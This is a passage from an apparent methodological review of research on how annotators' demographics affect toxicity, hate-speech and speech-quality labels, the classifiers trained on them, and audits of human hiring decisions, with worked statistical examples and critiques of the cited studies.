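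The result depends on which labels researchers hold back for testing. If the raters in the test data also appear in the training data, a model may learn to recognise individuals from their profiles. Researchers can rule this out by holding back every label from some of the raters.

### Why a real group difference can predict little

Suppose every rater has a strictness score. Women average 55 and men 50, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The two curves overlap so much that a randomly chosen woman is stricter than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time. Someone who guessed 52.5 for everybody would typically be off by 15.2 points. Guessing 55 for women and 50 for men reduces the typical error to 15.0 points.

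The difference in averages is real, and a sample of 100 women and 100 men would probably reveal it, but you can infer little about any one person from it. Judging individuals by their group's average would be the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trace this idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson. They still accept that a group average can be a useful first guess about a stranger.

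### Opposite results from the same ratings

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a rater's group helps predict that rater's labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, a sample from a larger dataset that Kumar and colleagues released in 2021. The baseline model passes each comment through a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater. Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer for each group between the language model and the output layers, so that all raters aged 25 to 34, for example, shared one. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups, which kept the extra layers but broke their link to real attributes.

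The table shows F1 scores for some of the groups. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, and these scores weight toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
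| Ages 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Ages 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

No difference was significant for these attributes, or for education or sexual orientation, and shuffled groups usually did slightly better than real ones. But the baseline had already learned from about 17 labels by each rater, so the experiment shows only that a rater's group adds little to what a model learns from those labels, not that groups carry no information. It also tested only one attribute at a time.

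Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same dataset and found a large benefit. Their language model predicted each person's rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, from the comment and a sentence describing the rater's age, race, gender, education, politics, religion, parenthood and sexuality. Some versions also included survey answers, such as which kinds of site the rater used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem.

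| Information given to the model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and rater ID | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

These results are from the final test set. On the validation set, the error fell from 0.87 to 0.77 with demographics and to 0.69 with both kinds of information.

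Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Fleisig and colleagues compared a model given the rater's profile with one given no information about the rater, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues started from a model that already accounted for each rater's habits. A profile could easily help in the first comparison and add nothing in the second.

A rater's profile of demographics and survey answers can also identify that person. Fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater. Fleisig and colleagues split their data by comment, and each person had rated about 20 comments, so most raters in the test set probably also appeared in the training set. The model could then have used profiles to recognize individual raters.

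The poor result with rater IDs doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though an ID identifies a rater exactly. The model had to learn what thousands of arbitrary numbers meant from about 20 labels each, while it had already learned something about what "conservative" or "religious" means. IDs can evidently help a lot when a model is able to use them well. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier model, Jury Learning, whose error on this dataset was 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with demographics and IDs.

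Training problems add to the uncertainty. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model one attribute at a time, gender raised the error to 1.0, even though a model can ignore a useless input. Four of these single-attribute models have identical scores on all three measures, which suggests that they failed to learn and gave almost every comment the same rating. If training problems can raise the error by 0.12 points, a gain of 0.09 from demographics is weaker evidence that demographics help prediction.

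Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that the 2023 study found no effect because it looked at attributes separately. They combined about eight attributes into one profile and trained a model to place raters who agreed about a comment close together and those who disagreed far apart. Their model reached an F1 of 0.645 on the same toxicity data, compared with 0.486 for a model given only the text, and 0.725 compared with 0.415 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

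Most of the hate-speech gain comes from a weak baseline. The text-only model was trained on majority votes but tested on individual labels, and it did unusually badly with the language encoder used for the main results. With two other encoders, its F1 for hate speech was about 0.70, and adding profiles raised it by only one point. The gain for toxicity was between three and four points. Zhang and Çöltekin also split their data by comment, and nearly all of the hate-speech raters in the test set had appeared in training, so richer profiles may have helped by identifying individual raters more precisely.

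They add that the earlier model had too few labels to train a separate layer for each rater. That may be true, but sharing a layer with similar raters should help most when each rater has few labels, and it didn't.

### New comments and new raters

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the ratings from the text alone, from the text and the rater's ID, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from all of these. They repeated each main experiment 30 times.

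For new texts labeled by raters seen in training, demographics improved the predictions slightly but consistently. Rater IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no further difference. For new raters, demographics gave a negligible improvement over text alone.

To find out why demographics had helped with familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose demographic profile was unique with people who shared a common one. In the offensiveness data, for example, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, while only one was a black man in his sixties with a college degree. The improvement was concentrated among people with unique profiles, so the model seems to have used the profiles mainly to identify individual raters. If it had learned how being a woman or having a degree affects ratings, it should have predicted the people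 with common profiles better too.

Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possibility, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. But that alone wouldn't explain why demographics barely helped predict new raters' labels.

The result for new raters still doesn't rule out modest group effects. For offensiveness, the model was trained on ratings from 183 people and tested on ratings from 53 others. These ratings come from POPQUORN, where even the full set of 262 raters is too few to reveal small gaps reliably. A model trained on fewer people, with many combinations of attributes, would easily miss them. The three studies of the Kumar data didn't test their models on new raters, although that dataset has 17,280 raters and would allow a much stronger test.

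A person's past behaviour tends to predict their labels better than their group does. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what people had revealed about themselves on Reddit to predict their verdicts on other people's conduct. Demographic facts were the most useful kind of disclosure, but five similar comments by the same person worked better.

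### Asking a language model to answer as a group member

In demographic prompting, a developer skips the training and tells a language model to judge a text as, say, a Black woman would, then uses the answer in place of a human rating. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 openly available models, none among today's strongest, on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings from *Beyond Demographics*.

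They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of the group had given. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the prompt included no profile, every model's distribution was closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

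Eleven of the models came in two versions, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. Profiles moved the base models' predictions closer to every group's labels. They moved the instruction-tuned models' predictions slightly closer to the labels of white people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its predictions about 0.3 points further from Black raters' labels. For Black women, the predictions moved 0.35 points further away.

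The next table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for all raters, and how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Actual difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
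| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles trigger stereotypes. The result for women is good evidence of this, because the models raised their ratings for a group that didn't differ from the average. The evidence for Black raters is weaker, because the models overshot by 0.11 points, about one standard error of the gap between Black and white raters in this dataset, and the published confidence intervals reflect variation between models rather than between people.

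An overshoot of 0.11 points also can't explain why the predictions ended up 0.3 points further away. Perhaps the models already overestimated how offensive comments were without a profile, or the profile raised their ratings of the wrong comments.

The base models started out rating comments as too offensive, and almost any profile lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to everyone's. Their improvement therefore doesn't prove that they picked up differences between groups. Similarly, the models generally underrated politeness, and profiles raised their ratings and improved the match, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

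### What a small gain can hide

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why group information may matter more for averages than for individuals. When a model predicts the average label of n raters, its expected squared error is:

error from misjudging the raters' expected average + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variation between people that their group doesn't explain. Suppose σ² is 0.20 and knowing the raters' groups removes an error of 0.01. For a single rater, the total error falls from 0.21 to 0.20, which is easy to miss. For the average of 20 raters, it falls by half, from 0.02 to 0.01.

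Their experiments, on POPQUORN and two other datasets, seem to show this pattern. Prompted models that were given profiles and told to reason about them predicted individual labels hardly any better (balanced accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.588). But their squared error in predicting each comment's average label fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. A model given only the text predicts the same yes or no for every rater, so its predicted average is always 0 or 1. Adding profiles makes the predictions vary, so the average falls between 0 and 1, which usually reduces the squared error even if the variation is random. When the text-only models directly estimated the share of raters who would object to a comment, their squared error was 0.065, half that of the averaged predictions with profiles. Shuffling the profiles among the raters, as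 Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would show how much of the gain depends on each rater having their own profile.

Wang and colleagues have some more direct evidence that the models had information about groups. When the prompted models reasoned about a profile, they were better than chance, by less than four percentage points, at identifying which comments a group would find unusually offensive or inoffensive, after allowing for the group's general strictness.

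The make-up of a panel can affect the final label even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help a model predict that rater's labels more accurately. Suppose 45% of women and 35% of men would call a comment toxic. The best guess for any individual is "not toxic", so knowing a rater's gender doesn't improve accuracy. But if three people vote independently and the majority sets the label, a panel of women will call the comment toxic 43% of the time and a panel of men 28% of the time.

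A large gain is ambiguous too, since it may come from recognising individuals and not from any pattern that their group shares.

### Asking raters what shaped their judgement

All of these models give a rater the same profile for every text. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers which parts of their identity mattered for each judgement. The workers rated the fairness of a job advert and a skincare advert, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. Five also gave interviews.

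The aspects of their identity people named depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advert's mention of a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when she objected to the skincare advert. People who shared an attribute could also react in opposite ways. One woman felt good about the skincare advert's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

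Such accounts aren't a reliable record of what caused a rating. The researchers wrote the adverts to raise issues of gender discrimination and then asked people to connect their answers to their identity, so it isn't surprising that they did. One worker explained her objection in terms of income but tagged it as gender. She also rated the job advert "very fair" and noticed only while reflecting that its demand for native English speakers might exclude fluent bilinguals. The exercise can therefore change the judgement it is meant to explain. It is also slow, taking 32 minutes on average for two texts, and some workers found it upsetting or gave only token answers.

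Arzberger and colleagues didn't test whether these accounts predict labels. A study could do so by giving one model each rater's full profile and another only the attributes that the rater had named for similar texts. If the second model predicted new labels better, that would suggest that fixed profiles miss some of the influence of group membership.

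## Tracing rater-group effects into trained classifiers and their explanations

A labeling difference between rater groups affects the people a classifier judges only if it changes the classifier's decisions. Majority voting may cancel the difference out, or the classifier may fail to learn it. Researchers can test for an effect by training a separate classifier on each group's labels and comparing the results. Goyal and colleagues did this with their three rater pools, but they trained only one classifier per pool, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference between classifiers came from chance.

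### One classifier per rater group

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained 20 classifiers for each rater group, each on a different random split of the data. Raters saw pairs of similar comments that mention different social groups, such as a question about how many Muslims live in a town and the same question about Lutherans. They judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and the classifiers learned to predict their answers.

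The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "unfair" pairs and the accuracy on the rest. Guessing scores 50%.

| Test labels from | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Raters under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Raters aged 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

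The middle column is higher in only two rows, but it would be higher in every row if classifiers simply absorbed a group's views. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents, switching the training group changed accuracy by less than two points.

The results for race show slight signs of a matching effect. Classifiers trained on white raters' labels did better on both test sets, but their advantage was 8.4 points on white raters' labels and only 2.8 points on non-white raters' labels. It isn't clear why some groups' labels train better classifiers. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because labels from about 440 younger raters trained better classifiers than labels from about 2,160 older ones.

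On a test set with all raters' labels, accuracy differed significantly between classifiers trained on labels from women and men, from white and non-white raters, and from younger and older raters. But the 20 runs reshuffle the same people's labels, so the result shows only that these particular groups' labels train different classifiers. Labels from two random groups of raters might do the same. Training on randomly shuffled groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, would show how much difference to expect by chance.

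Another problem is that most of the older data lacked raters' own opinions, so Agis Lerner and colleagues trained on each rater's guess at what the average American would say. Group differences in these guesses can run opposite to those in raters' own opinions. Raters aged 38 and over had lower odds than younger raters of personally accepting unequal treatment of the two comments (an odds ratio of 0.85), but higher odds of expecting the average American to accept it (1.27). A classifier trained on the guesses learns what a group believes about other people, so it is a poor test of whether classifiers inherit the group's own preferences.

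A majority vote among the group-trained classifiers was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the labels for eight of nine broad groups and for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and it was never significantly worse. Giving each group equal weight may have helped, but a vote among several models often beats a single model regardless of who labelled the data. Comparing this vote with one among classifiers trained on random subsets would separate the two explanations.

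### Raters' stereotypes and classifiers' errors

Race and age only roughly indicate what a rater believes, so Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues measured beliefs directly in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021). They asked 857 Americans how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent a typical member of each of eight social groups was. The same people then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not.

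People who considered a group more intelligent marked more posts about it as hate speech, by 3% for each point on an eight-point scale. Someone who marked four of the seven posts when rating the group's intelligence at the bottom of the scale would be expected to mark about 4.9 when rating it at the top. How warm a group seemed made no significant difference.

To test whether stereotypes affect a classifier, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. They trained a classifier on a random 80% of the posts, counted its errors on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They had no questionnaires from the assistants, so they measured stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words used in similar contexts. A group counts as stereotypically competent if the list for its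 name is similar to the lists for words such as "capable".

The classifier wrongly flagged more harmless posts and missed more hate speech when the posts were about groups whose names were further from words for competence and warmth. A one-point rise in competence (presumably one standard deviation) went with 20% fewer false positives and 10% fewer false negatives.

This doesn't show that the classifier got its stereotypes from the raters. The embeddings came from Wikipedia text. The classifier also started from a language model trained on a large body of text, so it could have picked up the same associations before it was trained on any labels. The research assistants also disagreed more about posts that mention these groups, so the posts may just be harder to judge.

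A more basic problem with using errors as the measure is that an error here means a departure from the assistants' majority vote. If the assistants shared a stereotype and the classifier learned it perfectly, its predictions would match their labels, and the error count would be zero even though the classifier had inherited their bias.

The statistics are also questionable. The 100 runs reuse the same posts, which makes the margins of error too narrow. By the paper's definitions, the classifier gave false positives on 58% of the posts that mention the average group and false negatives on 12%, which would mean it was wrong about most posts that mention a social group.

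### Women and men as listeners

Developers of synthetic speech ask listeners to score audio clips from 1 to 5, then train a model to predict the average score. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *MOS-Bias* that men gave slightly higher scores than women (2.99 against 2.89) on about 5,000 clips with eight listeners each. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst clips and 0.03 for the best. The paper's significance tests treat 39,365 ratings as independent although each listener rated many clips, so the p-values are too small.

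Ren and colleagues then trained a model on the average scores, without giving it anyone's gender. Its mean squared error was 0.372 against the men's average score for each clip and 0.430 against the women's, even though women had supplied slightly more of the ratings. They conclude that the average score encodes male standards and that the model inherits them.

The 0.10-point gap between men's and women's average scores is too small to explain the model's larger error against women's scores. Predictions centred exactly on the men's average would have added only 0.10² = 0.01 to that error, but the difference is 0.058. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because women's ratings have about 9% more variance, which makes their averages harder to predict. The model ranked clips about equally well for both groups, with correlations of 0.806 for men and 0.802 for women. A model that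 overrated every clip would also be closer to the men's scores, whatever it had learned about gender. The average signed error for each group would show whether this happened.

Ren and colleagues also built a model with separate outputs for women's and men's scores. The error fell to 0.332 for men and 0.366 for women. But the same model's output for the overall average had errors of 0.335 and 0.366, so most of the improvement came from the new training method rather than from matching the output to the listener's gender.

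### Whose labels does a finished model match?

Auditors often cannot retrain a model on each group's labels, because the training data are private or the raters' attributes are unknown. They can still recruit new raters, have them rate items the model has classified, and see which group's ratings the model's outputs match best.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared dataset labels and model outputs with ratings from 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. The volunteers took part through a website that lets people compare their answers with those of other people and AI systems. They judged 300 everyday actions for social acceptability or 300 posts for hate speech. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each item, then correlated these averages with a dataset's labels or a model's output.

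The labels in Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset, correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of native English speakers and 0.46 with those of non-native speakers. The figures were 0.69 for white raters, 0.57 for Asian raters, 0.56 for Black raters and 0.43 for Latino raters. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, young and college-educated people. One exception was Google's Perspective, whose scores correlated less with the ratings of white raters (0.29) than with those of Black (0.32) or Asian raters (0.35).

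These comparisons favour groups with many ratings, because an average of several ratings contains less noise than one rating. If two raters from a group correlate at ρ, then:

correlation for an average of k ratings = correlation for one rating × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The next table applies this formula to the Dynahate results, using each group's published agreement for ρ. The ranges for the smaller groups reflect uncertainty about how evenly their ratings were spread over the posts.

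| Raters | Ratings per post | Published correlation | Rough correlation for one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Asian | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Black | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Latino | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Native English speakers | 12.1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Other first languages | 3.4 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The gap between white and Black raters disappears, but the gap by first language remains. This is plausible because people may miss insults in a language they learned later. Santy and colleagues also report lower alignment with non-binary people, but these raters supplied only 329 of the hate-speech ratings, about one per post, so noise may explain some of that gap too.

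A correlation also doesn't measure how strictly each group rates. If one group rated every post a point more hateful than another group did, both groups would have the same correlation with the model. The method can therefore miss a group main effect entirely.

### The Ghost Annotator

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's mismatch with a rater using the model's probabilities instead of only its final labels. The mismatch score is the average squared difference between those probabilities and a distribution that puts 100% on the rater's choice. Suppose a model gives a post a 70% chance of a 0 and a 30% chance of a 1 on an offensiveness scale from 0 to 4. The score is (0.3² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.036 for a rater who chose 0, and (1² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.316 for a rater who chose 4.

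They summarise each rater by the quartiles of the rater's mismatch scores, the three values that divide the scores into four equal parts. They summarise the model in the same way, using only posts where it chose a label that no human rater had chosen. This summary is the "ghost annotator". They then find the quarter of raters whose summaries are most similar to the ghost's and calculate what share of each demographic group falls in that quarter. If demographics made no difference, the share would be about 25% in every group.

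Lai and colleagues tested four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They built ghosts from four datasets, but only one had enough raters from different regions to compare groups. With ghosts from the other three datasets, the lowest share was always about 22%, among men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. The highest was about 29%, among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the models picked up a bias before any task-specific training.

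The evidence is much weaker than the consistency suggests. There were 169 raters in the African group and 133 in the Oceanian one, so each share is only about one standard error from 25%. With ten groups, chance alone would usually produce highest and lowest shares further from 25% than these. Repeating the analysis with more models and datasets doesn't strengthen the evidence, because every version uses the same raters and so repeats any accident in who they were.

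When the ghosts came from the same dataset as the raters, some shares were further from 25%, but the results differed between models. The African men's share was 13% for the smaller Llama model and 27% for the larger one.

A high similarity also doesn't mean that the model and the rater agree. The researchers use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions among the three quartiles and ignores their size. It treats a rater with quartiles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as identical to one with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, although the model's mismatch with the second rater is twice as large.

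### Searching for subgroups with more errors

Both methods compare groups that the researcher chose beforehand, so they can miss other subgroups on which a model does badly, such as older authors who write about one topic. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from testing research that searches for such subgroups.

The program starts with the model's errors (prediction minus observed label) and sorts them by some characteristic, such as the author's age. It subtracts the average error and adds up the results one by one. If age makes no difference, the running total should wander around zero. If the model underrates younger authors, the total drifts down through the young authors and back up through the old ones. The test statistic is the largest distance from zero:

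S = largest |running total| / (σ√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of items. A value of S above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose there are 400 essays, σ is 1, and the errors average 0.2 below the overall mean for the younger half of the authors and 0.2 above it for the older half. The largest total is 200 × 0.2 = 40, so S = 40 / 20 = 2, and the program splits the data at the age dividing the two halves. With 100 essays, S would be 1, and the program would not split the data.

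The program repeats the test on the squared errors to find groups for which predictions are erratic rather than consistently too high or low. It makes the split with the strongest evidence, after correcting for the number of characteristics, and then searches within each part to build a tree of subgroups.

In simulations with no real difference between groups, this version of FairTree falsely detected one at most 5% of the time. With 500 items and two equal groups, it detected a difference of 0.2 points in 94% of simulations. It was less reliable for small groups, detecting a difference of 0.25 points in 91% of simulations when the affected group made up a fifth of the 500 items, but in only 32% when it made up a tenth. It can also attribute a difference to the wrong characteristic. When the model marked down essays on one topic that boys and girls chose at different rates, FairTree always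 detected a problem but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of simulations.

An auditor could look for rater effects by giving FairTree one row per rating and including each rater's age and gender. This might reveal rater groups whose labels the model predicts badly. But the test assumes that rows are independent, so it would need changes to handle many ratings from one person.

FairTree treats ordinary combined labels as correct, a weakness it shares with the error counts on the Gab posts. Like the earlier audit of a comment filter, it can count correct decisions as errors.

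### Dividing a prediction among words

Explanation methods aim to show why a model made a prediction. A common one for text is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among the words of the input. Each word's share is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

Suppose a classifier gives a comment with two important phrases the following chances of being sexist:

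- neither phrase: 10%
- "woman" only: 30%
- "asking for trouble" only: 20%
- both: 70%

Adding "woman" raises the chance by 20 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35 points. Adding "asking for trouble" raises the chance by 10 points if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full increase from 10% to 70%.

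In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a classifier of sexist tweets in English and Spanish. The most influential English words included "slut", "women", "girls" and "wife". They take this as evidence that the classifier relies on the content of tweets, not on raters' demographics. But SHAP divides a prediction among the classifier's inputs, and the only input was the text. It couldn't have attributed any of the prediction to raters' demographics, however strongly those had affected the labels.

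The same study used a regression to measure demographic effects on the labels. Each tweet had six raters, and the model included random intercepts for raters and tweets. Women and men did not differ significantly. The odds of a "sexist" label were lower for Latino raters than for white raters (odds ratio 0.46), lower for raters with only a high-school education than for those with a bachelor's degree (0.63), and far lower for raters living in Africa than for those in Europe (0.06).

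The ratio for Black raters was 5.5, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to these raters' experience of discrimination. That explanation is doubtful, since the published table doesn't mark the ratio as significant, and many of the Black raters presumably lived in Africa. Multiplying 5.5 by the ratio for raters in Africa, 0.06, gives about 0.3, so the model implies that a Black rater in Africa is less likely than a white European to call a tweet sexist. Regressions typically produce large estimates in opposite directions when two characteristics overlap so much that their effects can hardly be separated.

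The paper is mistaken in saying that demographics account for only 8% of the variation in labels, because that 8% is the fixed residual variance of a logistic regression. In the paper's own results, the variance on the log-odds scale was 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages, and the residual variance is always π²/3, or 3.29. The first three make up 39.56 / 42.85 = 92.3% of the total, and the residual makes up the other 7.7%. The residual would be the same size whether demographics mattered a lot or not at all, so the 8% can't be used even as an upper limit on their effect.

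Mohammadi and colleagues also asked four language models, all now outdated, to label tweets with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. Adding a profile changed accuracy by −6 to +2 percentage points. Putting the words with high SHAP values in bold improved the smallest model's accuracy (from 50% to 59% in English) but didn't consistently improve the others'. They combined six answers per tweet into one and apparently compared it with a single human label. That comparison can't show whether a profile makes a model better at imitating a particular group, because that would require comparing the model's answers with that group's labels.

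### Why word attributions miss rater effects

Suppose women and men label the same comments, and a developer trains a separate classifier on each group's labels. The table shows invented SHAP values, in log-odds, for the comment "A woman who travels alone is asking for trouble." The baseline is the classifier's output before it considers any words, and words not listed contribute nothing.

| | Men's labels | Women's labels, if women are stricter about everything | Women's labels, if women are stricter about comments on women |
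|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| "woman" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| "asking for trouble" | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chance of "sexist" | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Each column accurately explains its own classifier. A developer who has only one column will see that "asking for trouble" and "woman" raised the score, which seems reasonable, but won't see that other raters' labels would have produced different numbers. The classifier has learned its raters' standard for what counts as "sexist". SHAP shows how the words lead to that label but doesn't identify whose standard the classifier learned.

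Comparing classifiers trained on different groups provides the missing information, but researchers should compare baselines and predictions as well as word values, because the word values alone may not be enough. In the middle column, women's general strictness (a group main effect) appears only in the baseline, and every word has the same value as in the men's column. In the last column, women are stricter only about comments on women (a rater-target interaction), and this appears in the value of "woman". Real classifiers don't combine words so simply, so a main effect could also change the word values.

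Such a comparison also needs repeated training runs and shuffled rater groups, because two classifiers trained on the same labels can give a word different SHAP values. Researchers need to know how much a word's value varies by chance before they treat a difference in it as evidence of a group's perspective.

### Do different meanings drive ratings?

An analyst can also skip the classifier and put the rater's group directly into a model of the ratings. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, did this with 44,813 records from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, all for comments about people of color. They used word embeddings to represent each comment's meaning as 62 numbers, then fitted this regression:

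score = α + β·x + γm + δ·(x × m) + error

Here x is the comment's meaning and m is the rater's race, coded as white or non-white. β describes the meanings that go with high hate-speech scores overall, and δ describes how this pattern changes with the rater's race. The researchers interpret δ by finding which words lie in its direction.

The pattern was mostly the same in both rater groups, with slurs, calls for killing and comparisons to vermin at the hateful end. The interaction was significant but explained only 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the rest of the model, or about 0.7% of the total. Words for physical attack and disease were associated with higher scores somewhat more strongly among white raters. Among non-white raters, the same was true of some Spanish-language material and emotional comments about race. These themes changed considerably when the researchers used different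 embeddings, so they are at best hypotheses.

The analysis doesn't account for repeated ratings by one person, as Ostrowicki and Plisiecki acknowledge, so its p-values are too small. The score is a bigger problem. Kennedy and colleagues define it as a property of the comment, estimated from all its raters' answers after adjusting for their severity. If the analysis used the score as they define it, a white rater and a Black rater of the same comment have the same outcome, so the interaction can't come from different judgements. It could arise only because the records from white and non-white raters cover different comments, whether by chance or because the raters disagreed about which comments were about people of color. Repeating the analysis with each rater's own answers, and with intercepts for raters and comments, would test the original question.

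### Giving the model information about the rater

The network that Kennedy and colleagues trained on this corpus makes some of the raters' influence visible. It takes a comment's text and the rater's estimated severity as inputs and predicts the answers to the ten rating questions. The Rasch formula then converts those answers into a single hate-speech score. An ordinary classifier predicts the score directly from the comment.

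The ten answers explain the score. Two comments might get similar scores, one because the network predicts that raters will find it very insulting and the other because it predicts that they will see a call for violence. This explanation is easier to check than a list of influential words, since a person can read the comment and decide whether it calls for violence. The answers don't show which words led to them, but SHAP could.

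Because rater severity is an input, a user can also change it while keeping the text the same. The predicted answers should change, but the final score should stay about the same because the Rasch formula adjusts for severity. If the score changes a lot, the adjustment has failed for that comment.

The extra structure did not reduce accuracy. The best version had an average error of 0.849 on the hate-speech scale, compared with 0.861 for a network that predicted the score directly. The difference is tiny, and the two networks differed in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the severity input.

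One severity figure per rater can't represent the leanings that Sachdeva and colleagues found in the same corpus. A developer could add each rater's group, or an estimated leaning for each target group, as another input. SHAP could then assign that input a separate value, and the developer could see how much the prediction changes when only the rater's group changes. The developer would have to test this on new raters, as with the prediction models in the previous section.

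## Auditing human judgements of people when the correct answer is unknown

Employers, universities, hospitals and courts keep records of how their staff judged people, and developers train classifiers on those records. A hiring record typically shows who applied and whom the recruiter chose, but not the recruiter's age, race or gender. Often only one person judged each applicant, so an auditor can't compare how different groups of raters judged the same applicant. The main concern is instead unequal treatment of the groups being judged, for example by a recruiter who overlooks qualified women. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

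### What selection rates leave out

The simplest audit compares how often each target group gets a positive decision. For example, under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's creates a presumption of adverse impact. This rule is a looser version of demographic parity and has the same weaknesses. A recruiter can fail the test even if every decision is correct, or pass it while overlooking the best candidates from one group.

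Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, give the example of the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. A team can satisfy the rule by interviewing weak candidates, either deliberately or because a recruiter knows too little about a group to judge its members well.

BARP handles the missing correct answers by assuming that the groups are equal, and a sensitivity analysis shows how many wrong decisions would overturn a finding. Neither method shows how many decisions were actually wrong. Finding that out requires some outside information about the correct decisions.

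### Using a few expert labels

A firm that can't check every decision may still be able to check a few hundred. A panel of senior recruiters with plenty of time could assess a sample of applicants, and its verdicts would then serve as the correct answers. The recruiters under audit probably never judged those applicants, so Dong and colleagues use a model of each recruiter to connect the two sets of decisions:

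1. Train a model on each recruiter's past decisions, so that it predicts whom that recruiter would accept.
2. Adjust the model's cut-offs for women and men separately, so that in each group it accepts c times as many people as the recruiter did.
3. Apply the model to the applicants whom the panel assessed.
4. Calculate the model's true positive rates for women and men, treating the panel's verdicts as correct. The gap between them is the estimate of the recruiter's bias.

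The second step is needed because training can itself add bias. If a recruiter accepted 21 of 100 women and the model accepts only 12, the model will make the recruiter look harsher than he is. With c = 1, the model must also accept 21.

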